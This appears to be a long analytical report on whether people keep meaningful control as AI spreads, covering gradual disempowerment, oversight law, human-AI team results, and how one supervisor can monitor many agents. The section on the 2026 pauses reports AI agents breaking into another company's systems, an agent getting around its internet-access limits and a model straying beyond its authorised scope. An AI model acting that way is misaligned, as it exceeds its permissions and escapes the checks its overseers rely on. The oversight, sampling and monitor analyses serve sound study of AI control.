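The model leaves out most of what could delay the change or bring it forward. The faster insurers would find it harder to keep growing as they ran out of new customers, and a scandal over wrongly refused claims could ruin them. The slower insurers might copy them, and people would then leave the loop long before the two groups were equal in size. The slower insurers also keep growing in this model, and after 27 and a half years at 10% a year they would be nearly 14 times as large as at the start. Their staff could be approving more claims than ever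 while deciding a much smaller share of the total.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. They consider the second reason more important but easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on human work.

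In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A woman who assesses insurance claims can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn their living by providing it. She can pay for it because other people need her to assess claims, and none of them has to care about the others for this to work.

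Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to more complicated ones. AI might take over those as well. If the assessor's company replaced her with agents, she would lose her wage, and her union would lose the power to stop claims processing by striking. Even before AI took over the job, a student who expected that to happen in five years wouldn't spend four years training for it, so the company would have even fewer qualified people to choose over AI.

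Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm any ideology could do. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas themselves. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and later models trained on these posts and articles. A few lines of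 text could then make a model from another company behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives governments a reason to build schools when they need skilled workers and to listen to soldiers when they need them to fight willingly. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can pay its army and its elites without asking much of other citizens. Such a state could also replace its police with machines that would not refuse orders. The comparison supports their argument only up to a point, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

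Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others can just move the problem from one part to another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays the former assessor an income. She is no longer poor, but she now depends on the state, which no longer needs her. If she and her neighbours then ask the state to regulate AI-made propaganda, the state gains power over what they hear at a time when they have less power over the state than they used to. Meanwhile, the companies can use their profits to influence the law and public opinion.

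People could lose their influence step by step even if every AI agent did what its ministry or company asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers historical comparisons for each step but does not measure how far any of them has gone.

### Whether the owners of AI would give up power

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that people could lose power to AI systems that obey them. In online exchanges about the paper, one critic argued that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power and would refuse any arrangement that took it away, and that an AI on their side would warn them. On this view, the paper's argument either assumes misaligned AI after all or describes a few people gaining power over the rest.

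Kulveit replied that AI systems in an institution would probably serve the institution, not the person at its head. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has had little say over them for centuries. Another participant objected that kings did not lose this power quietly. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. That looks more like a violent takeover, and later kings knew what had happened to earlier ones. The example shows that someone can keep a title without the power, but it is weak evidence that rulers don't notice when they lose power.

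The same participant did see a peaceful cause of the kings' decline. Many of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and nobles who read them came to agree that they themselves should have less power. AI systems that produced most of a society's culture might persuade people in a similar way. But the participant suggested that if entertaining AI were cheap, groups who wanted people to stay in charge could produce equally appealing material for a small part of the total budget, and people would then choose what they preferred. Kulveit, however, had already argued that culture largely determines what people prefer, and if that is right, their free choices might not protect them.

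People who own nothing also have little reason to be reassured by the argument that owners keep control. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but if nobody needed her work, she would depend on whoever had kept their shares. She would lose nearly as much influence as in Kulveit's version, though other people would gain it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about coups would then be more pressing than Kulveit's.

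Another dispute concerned two competing groups, each with its own AI. The first group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected the first group to win, though its members would also lose power. A critic replied that the second group's AI could grow just as fast and still let its members decide in the end what to do with the gains. The condition would then only delay the second group at the beginning, perhaps by a month, while it made its AI trustworthy.

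In the market-share model, a group that doubles in size every year and waits for one month stays about 6% smaller than it would have been. A group that grows more slowly than its rivals every year eventually has almost no share left. Checking each decision slows a group down every day, whereas choosing the final goals may barely slow it at all. So the critic may be right that competition lets people keep their say over goals, even if it removes them from daily decisions. But if every new generation of AI needed another month of checks, the group would fall further behind each time.

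In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios underestimate how people would act together. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, although people also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. People act on what they expect, much as a rumour can empty a sound bank. If enough workers expected AI to make them powerless, strikes and bans could come long before AI was able to do so. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" because expectations about AI would cause it, and not necessarily AI itself.

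This criticism is fair, but it makes timing important. Claims assessors could cause serious trouble by striking today, but not once agents had replaced them. People have the most power to resist while the threat is still hard to see. Resistance might not end well either. Jedlička includes major social conflict among the likely results.

Finally, some people wouldn't object to the outcome if it were peaceful. When Kulveit posted the paper on an online forum, Matthew Barnett pointed out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. The comparison fits relative disempowerment quite well, since aristocrats who lost influence could still live comfortably. It fits less well if the new elite neither needs people nor particularly cares about them, because the aristocrats lost their power to other humans.

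### What keeps a person in

A company that thinks only of profit will still keep a person where mistakes are expensive and delay is cheap. Roughly, it pays to have someone check a decision if:

chance that she catches an error × cost of the error > cost of her time and the delay

High stakes keep people in the loop for longer, but not indefinitely. Suppose an insurance assessor catches an error in one claim out of 200, and each error would cost the insurer the full value of the claim. On a $400 claim for a broken window, checking saves $2 on average. If her time costs $20, the company will stop checking. On a $2 million claim for a factory fire, checking saves $10,000 on average, so the company will pay $500 for a careful review. But if AI improved until she caught only one error in 20,000 claims, reviewing the fire claim would save only $100 on average and would no longer be worth the $500.

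The company also counts only its own losses. If an agent refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss unless a court or regulator makes the insurer pay. Liability can shift that loss to the company and give it a reason to keep checking. But liability can also encourage companies to keep someone mainly to take the blame, as in Doctorow's example of the radiologist.

Customers may insist on a person for other reasons. Many people would want a human to tell them they have cancer, even if AI made the diagnosis. This would preserve the doctor's job but not necessarily her influence, because she might only be delivering the AI's diagnosis. The preference might not last, either. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can supply more patience and affection than people can, and some users already describe chatbots as close friends.

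Law can protect human decisions more firmly because it binds competitors too. If every insurer in a country must have a person approve refusals, none loses customers to a domestic rival by doing so. California took this approach in 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Otherwise, the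 article mostly requires someone to be on the loop, supervising the system without having to approve every decision.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Technical standards for the duties were late, so competition may not be the reason for the delay. But companies now have more time to build their work around systems that nobody oversees as the duties require.

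Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys the requirement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who supposedly checks them.

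Suppose an employer's AI system produces a list of 50 people to fire, and a manager approves it in an afternoon. That approval could satisfy a rule against decisions by AI alone, at least on paper. The 50 would be no better off than if the AI had decided alone, and they could no longer complain that no human had made the decision. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its overseers could do what it expected of them, and submit the plan to public review. If the agency couldn't produce that evidence, adding a person wouldn't make the system acceptable.

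### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic did not propose to stop alone, since rivals could then take the lead. It said that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure. TechCentral.ie reports that critics in the industry and the White House saw the proposal as a strategy for slowing down rivals. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

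In 2023 tens of thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Gizmodo, no pause followed, and Musk launched a competing AI company a few months later.

Yet within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, companies began to pause some of their work. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company announced another, broader pause. It also shelved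 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes restraint impossible. Managers at OpenAI stopped training the company's best models and held back a product even though rivals were close behind.

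But they stopped after their agents had already caused trouble. Continuing could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and further break-ins, so a company might have paused out of self-interest alone. By the standard of the market-share model, the companies also gave up little by pausing. A company that doubles in size every year and stops completely for two weeks ends up less than 3% smaller than it would have been. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work at about the same time.

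Company leaders disagreed about whether restraint could last without outside help. In September, Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, which suggests he doesn't expect companies to hold back for long on their own. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

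A lasting requirement for human approval would be much harder to maintain than a pause, because it would burden a company every week, even when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to release a better model.

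## Does a person still improve the result as AI gets better?

A rule that makes companies keep a person would be easier to defend if she improved the results. Whether she does depends partly on how often the AI is already right. Let a be the probability that the AI's answer is right, d the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. The two together beat the AI alone only if:

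(1 − a) × d > a × f

Suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's readings of 1,000 scans. She corrects half of its errors (d = 0.5) and overturns one in 20 of its correct readings (f = 0.05).

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects | Right readings she overturns | Net change in right readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | −39 |

The doctor adds six percentage points to accuracy when the AI is 80% accurate and subtracts about four when it is 98% accurate, though her skill is the same in both cases. She lowers accuracy once a, the AI's own accuracy, exceeds d ÷ (d + f), which here is about 91%. To improve on the 98% accurate system, she would have to overturn no more than about one in 100 of its correct readings. The errors that remain as AI improves are also likely to be the hard ones, so d, the share of errors she catches, may fall.

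The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it can understate her contribution. If the ten errors she corrects are missed tumours and the 49 she introduces only cause repeat scans, the hospital may well want to keep her.

She could also do better by reviewing fewer scans. Suppose the system that is right 98% of the time flagged the 50 scans it was least sure of, and these included all 20 of its errors. If she reviewed only those 50, she would correct ten errors and change one or two correct readings to wrong ones. The real gain would be smaller, because AI systems are often confident when they are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists made systematic mistakes in using the AI's predictions, and as long as they did, it was usually better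 to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

### The record from chess

Chess players have tested human-AI teams for longer than almost anyone else. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without engines. This time they tied 3–3, probably because the engines protected Topalov from the tactical mistakes that Kasparov was good at exploiting.

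In 2005, an online chess tournament was open to any combination of people and programs, a format called freestyle chess. Grandmasters entered with strong engines, but two American amateurs running three computers won. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat strong players who worked with them less well. In terms of the formula, the amateurs may have been better at judging when not to override the engine.

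In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in those years. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Both results can hold if the teams found the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they missed it. The engines with the smallest errors also generally had more time to calculate. By 2017 even a mixed result like this was hard to find. In a freestyle tournament that year, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-engine team came third.

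Correspondence chess gives people a better chance of improving the result, because players have days for each move and may use any engine. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). The early players had no engines.

| Final | Years | Draws | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
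| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 13th | 1989–1998 | 66 of 136 | 49% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 123 of 136 | 90% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

The federation's official table, ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, confirms that year's count of 13 wins in 136 games. Champions have also needed fewer wins over time. The winner of the 24th final won six of his 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. The winner of the 29th won three, and Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two wins.

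The slight fall in draws at the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn. Of the 120 games he did not play in, 116 were draws, according to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, and ten players shared the title, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). By 23 August 2026, players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games and drawn every one, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

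One reading is that the person no longer adds anything. If every player follows an engine and the engines are about equally strong, the games will be draws. A participant in *ELO rating*, an anonymous online discussion, described a recent qualifying game in which a player lost after ignoring the only good move, which even a weak engine found at once. On this account, players still affect the result, mainly by making it worse.

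The other reading is that chess play is already close to perfect. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so once players stop making serious mistakes, even a better partner can't turn a draw into a win. Engines have the same problem against each other. According to The Spectator, their main championship starts games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid a long series of draws. Those games show differences in strength that ordinary games don't. A run of draws is therefore poor evidence about what either partner contributes.

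Edwards thinks that people contributed until very recently. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which a published book and the engines of the time favored castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an endgame he couldn't win. He moved a rook instead and reached a winnable endgame that was too many moves away for the engines to detect. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he says the new ideas and long-term plans in his recent games were also his own, though he had a computer check them.

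He won two games in the 32nd final, one of them because of a clerical error. His most ambitious plan there also shows how little room was left for a person to improve the result. He spent 37 moves getting Sergey Osipov, who had Black, to advance one pawn to the square he wanted. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and they drew after 119 moves.

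Nobody seems to have entered an engine in a correspondence chess final with no person choosing among its moves, a test that could settle the question for that game. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's notation, we have f(K, L) from the finals but not f(K, 0). A participant in the online discussion predicted that an engine with three minutes a move would draw all its games, but knew nobody who could be bothered to try. If that prediction is right, a player's work no longer affects the result on either reading. The readings still have different implications for other fields. If chess is near its limit, we can infer little from it about medicine or research, where even the best results could be much better.

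### The baseline from earlier experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by how much the scores typically vary.

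Human-AI teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Against that stronger baseline, teams did worse on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review (−0.27). They seemed to do better on creating content (0.19), but only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from none. Tong treats this contrast as a "performance paradox", but the evidence for the loss on decisions is much stronger than the evidence for the gain on creation.

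The most useful comparison was between tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and tasks where the AI alone outperformed people. Teams did better than people alone in the first group (0.46) but worse than the AI alone in the second (−0.54). The override condition predicts this, because a person who is better than the AI has many errors to correct and can probably recognise them. As AI improves, more tasks will move from the first group to the second. Some have probably moved already, since nearly all these experiments predate the current language models.

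### Clinicians, forecasters and programmers

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so access to GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors even though it was better at diagnosing these cases. However, the cases had already been summarized, whereas in a clinic somebody first has to examine the patient and decide what belongs in the summary.

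Results from clinics look better for the combination of person and AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and interrupted them only when it detected a likely problem. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

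In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The system marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In results published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. Radiologists also did 44% less reading for the AI group.

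Both studies are good evidence that AI improves or at least maintains the work of clinicians. But for ethical reasons, neither had a group in which AI decided alone, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital removed the remaining radiologist.

Forecasting is a different case because a person and an AI system can combine their answers without either overruling the other. Suppose both estimate how much rain a valley will get. Let s be the typical size of the AI's errors, t the typical size of the person's, and r the correlation between them. Giving the person's estimate a small weight improves on the AI's as long as:

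r < s ÷ t

If a person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, combining her estimate with the AI's can still improve the result if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. When their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives her estimate a weight of one fifth and reduces the average squared error by 20% compared with using the AI alone. If the AI improves until her errors are ten times as large as its own, and the errors are still unrelated, the reduction is only about 1%. Her contribution shrinks as the AI gets better, but it doesn't have to become harmful if someone chooses the weights well.

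In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 17% to 28% more accurately after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better than letting the models decide how much to adjust. The human forecast came from a crowd, though, and one person's would probably have helped less. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and other colleagues gave some of 991 people an assistant based on GPT-4. These people forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than a group with a weaker model that offered no predictions. This again measures how much AI helps people. All these models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

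Trials with programmers have the same limitation. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did on their own open-source projects. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer, though afterwards they believed it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up, but it couldn't measure the effect reliably because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Researchers may soon struggle to measure how well people program without it.

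### A test that AI was meant to fail

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared people, AI and human-AI teams on programming, using the kind of centaur evaluation that Haupt and Brynjolfsson had proposed. Its 45 task templates deliberately included things that caused trouble for AI, such as vague requirements, diagrams and barely documented old code. They also included tedious work and unfamiliar methods, so that a person without AI would struggle to finish within an hour. Each of 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.

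| Who did the work | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 2.89% |
| Person alone | 18.89% |
| Person with Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.11% |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did even worse alone. The teams' advantage was largest on the hardest tasks, where people solved 6.7% alone and 23.3% with AI.

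We can learn little from these figures about how often programming needs a person, because Luo and colleagues kept a template only if AI nearly always failed it. A widely used model had to fail at least 95% of the trial tasks made from the template, and each of several leading models had to fail at least 90%. The low score for AI alone therefore results from how they chose the tasks. When a is close to zero, there are also almost no right answers for a person to override by mistake, so these tasks are the most favourable case for her under the override condition. The comparison between people alone and people with AI is more informative, though the participants were all students or recent graduates who already used coding agents regularly.

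The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues accept that later ones may solve some of the tasks alone. The benchmark could be most valuable if researchers gave the same tasks to each new generation of models and tracked which kinds of human help became unnecessary first.

Many participants also departed from the usual division of labour, in which the person plans and the AI writes the code. About half (51%) adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested, such as another algorithm. Among the 15 who did best, 12 had done so. The stronger programmers' contribution seems to have included recognising when the AI's idea was better than their own.

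### AI research

AI agents can now do much of the practical work in AI research, but people still supply something that the agents lack. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

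Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the agents should have succeeded if the work required only engineering. METR found that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, which suggests the same weakness.

OpenAI's figures cover far more work. In September, Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without the interventions, so the agents' success rate partly measures the people helping them. But the figure doesn't show what those people did. A researcher might correct an error, such as a misread graph, or she might change what counts as success by telling the agent to drop a promising line of work because another question matters more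 to her.

### Whether people lose the ability to help

A person may also contribute less because her own skills decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four clinics in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The clinics used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could see how well the doctors did without it.

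Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. If the patients were comparable, doctors detected adenomas in about 60 fewer people per 1,000. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients in the two periods may not have been comparable, because they were not randomly assigned. In the later period, examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors working alone had achieved before. Unless the AI made doctors worse while they were using it, this suggests that something else had changed, such as who came for an examination or how busy the clinics were. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but the six-point drop probably doesn't reliably measure how much skill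 the doctors lost.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial run for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking an agent's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

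Participants who had the assistant write everything did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain the ideas did about as well as the people without it. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with. The trial lasted only about an hour and measured what people failed to learn, so it doesn't establish that experts lose what they already know.

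Professional players of the board game Go seem to have gained skill from AI. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined over five million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of human play improved markedly after AI began to beat the best players. These players study with AI and then compete without it, so they get the unaided practice that a doctor misses when software points out every growth.

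Suppose the doctor with the 1,000 scans lost a fifth of her ability to catch the AI's errors, so that d fell from 0.5 to 0.4. With AI that was right 80% of the time, she would improve accuracy by four percentage points instead of six, and she would start to make the results worse once the AI's accuracy passed about 89% instead of 91%. Better AI therefore reduces her contribution much more than a loss of skill on this scale would. The loss would matter more when the system was down or faced a disease it hadn't been trained on, because the patients would then depend on her alone.

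### Being right and saying what is wanted

So far, a person's contribution has meant making the result more accurate. People can also contribute by saying what they want, but experiments rarely measure this because researchers usually decide what counts as success before anyone begins. Chess players have to win, and the Polish doctors had to find growths. *CentaurEval* comes closer to measuring it, since participants had to interpret vague requirements. But hidden tests already defined the correct interpretation, so participants were working out what someone else wanted.

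A man with slow-growing prostate cancer might have to choose between surgery and waiting with regular tests. An AI system might predict his chances of survival and incontinence better than any doctor. But he can't use the override condition to decide whether to follow its recommendation, because *a* has no definite value until he decides how much he would mind each outcome. If the system recommends surgery and he waits because he dreads incontinence more than a slightly higher risk of death, he hasn't turned a right answer into a wrong one.

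This contribution needn't shrink as AI becomes more accurate. It might even grow, because the choice of plan matters more when a system can carry out almost any plan. But people may lose this role when they lose the other one. If the hospital removes the doctor because she no longer improves the diagnosis, it may also remove the person who would have asked the patient what he was afraid of.

An experiment to measure this contribution would have to let participants want different things. Researchers could ask 100 couples to plan a garden with AI, remove the names from the plans, and see whether each couple could pick out its own. They could also have the AI produce a plan for each couple without asking them anything, and count how many couples preferred it to their own. If few couples recognised their own plan, their involvement would have made little difference, even if every plan was excellent.

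## How many agents can one person supervise?

A couple can review one garden plan in an evening, but someone who directs 1,000 agents can give each one very little attention. Her influence over the results depends on how she uses that attention. Researchers faced the same problem with robots long before language models could do much work alone. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise at once.

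In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate it. Their simplest robot drives in a given direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then waits. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort is roughly how long she needs to get it working well again. She can attend to other robots while this one works alone, so:

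fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1

If each agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a supervisor's attention, one person can supervise seven agents, attending to one while the other six work alone.

The formula assumes that the agents need her one after another. If they needed her at random times, several would sometimes need her at once. In a standard queueing model with the same averages, each of the seven agents would wait an average of about eight minutes each time it needed her, yet she would still be idle nearly a fifth of the time. The wait does little harm when a robot has stopped at a rock, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working in the meantime.

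Olsen and Goodrich knew that the formula was too optimistic. An operator has to remember what each robot was doing, so every intervention takes longer as she adds robots. A robot can also seem to be doing well while it drives quickly into a dead end. Operators often noticed this before the robot registered a problem, but how soon they stepped in depended on how much they trusted it. A trusting operator may therefore record a longer neglect time, and a higher fan-out, with the same robot.

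Crandall and Cummings (2007) studied operators with several robots and assumed that the robots did independent tasks. Supervision is harder when agents work together in a swarm, because one agent's mistake can become another's starting point, so a short lapse in the supervisor's attention may affect many agents.

A person supervising 1,000 agents has 3.6 seconds per hour for each one. If each intervention still took five minutes, every agent would have to work alone for about 83 hours at a time. If the agents could work alone for only 30 minutes, the person would have to finish each intervention in under two seconds. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the typical stretch of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. In early January 2026, only about one stretch in 1,000 lasted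 longer than 45 minutes. Many of those tasks were short, so the agents could probably have worked alone for longer, but supervising 1,000 agents clearly requires a different method.

### What a sample can catch

She could give up following each agent and read a random sample of their work instead. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents produces 100 records a day. One per cent of these is 1,000 records, which would take her more than eight hours at half a minute each. Suppose also that ten of the day's 100,000 records contain a serious violation, such as an agent copying customers' medical details to a public website. The chance that her sample includes at least one is:

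1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

| Violations that day | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

If ten violations happened every day, she would have a 95% chance of finding one within a month, but 300 would have happened by then. She could therefore use random sampling to estimate how common a fault was, but, as with Buterin's jury, it would do little to stop a rare one. The calculation also assumes that she recognises a violation when she reads it. If she recognised only half of them, her chance of finding one on the first day would drop to about 5%.

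Targeted review makes much better use of the same eight hours. If software ranked the records by risk and nine of the ten violations were in the top 1%, she could find up to nine. But she would never see the kinds of violation that the software ranked as low-risk, so it makes sense to spend part of her time on random records, where she could find what the ranking missed.

Alarms have a different weakness, which is that most of them can be false when real problems are rare. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. An AI reviewer catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in 200 safe actions. The supervisor receives about 5,090 alarms, and fewer than one in 50 is real. Checking a day's alarms at half a minute each would take her 42 hours. She can make the reviewer less sensitive and miss more dangerous actions, or she can let it block actions without asking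 her.

### How well people check

Anyone who approves an AI system's proposals is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own judgement or other evidence. This includes missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating they believed was from an AI system, but 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

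Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment that comes closer to supervising agents. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. As they worked, an agent repeatedly requested permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

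Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An AI reviewer that examined the same commands blocked 89% of them, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

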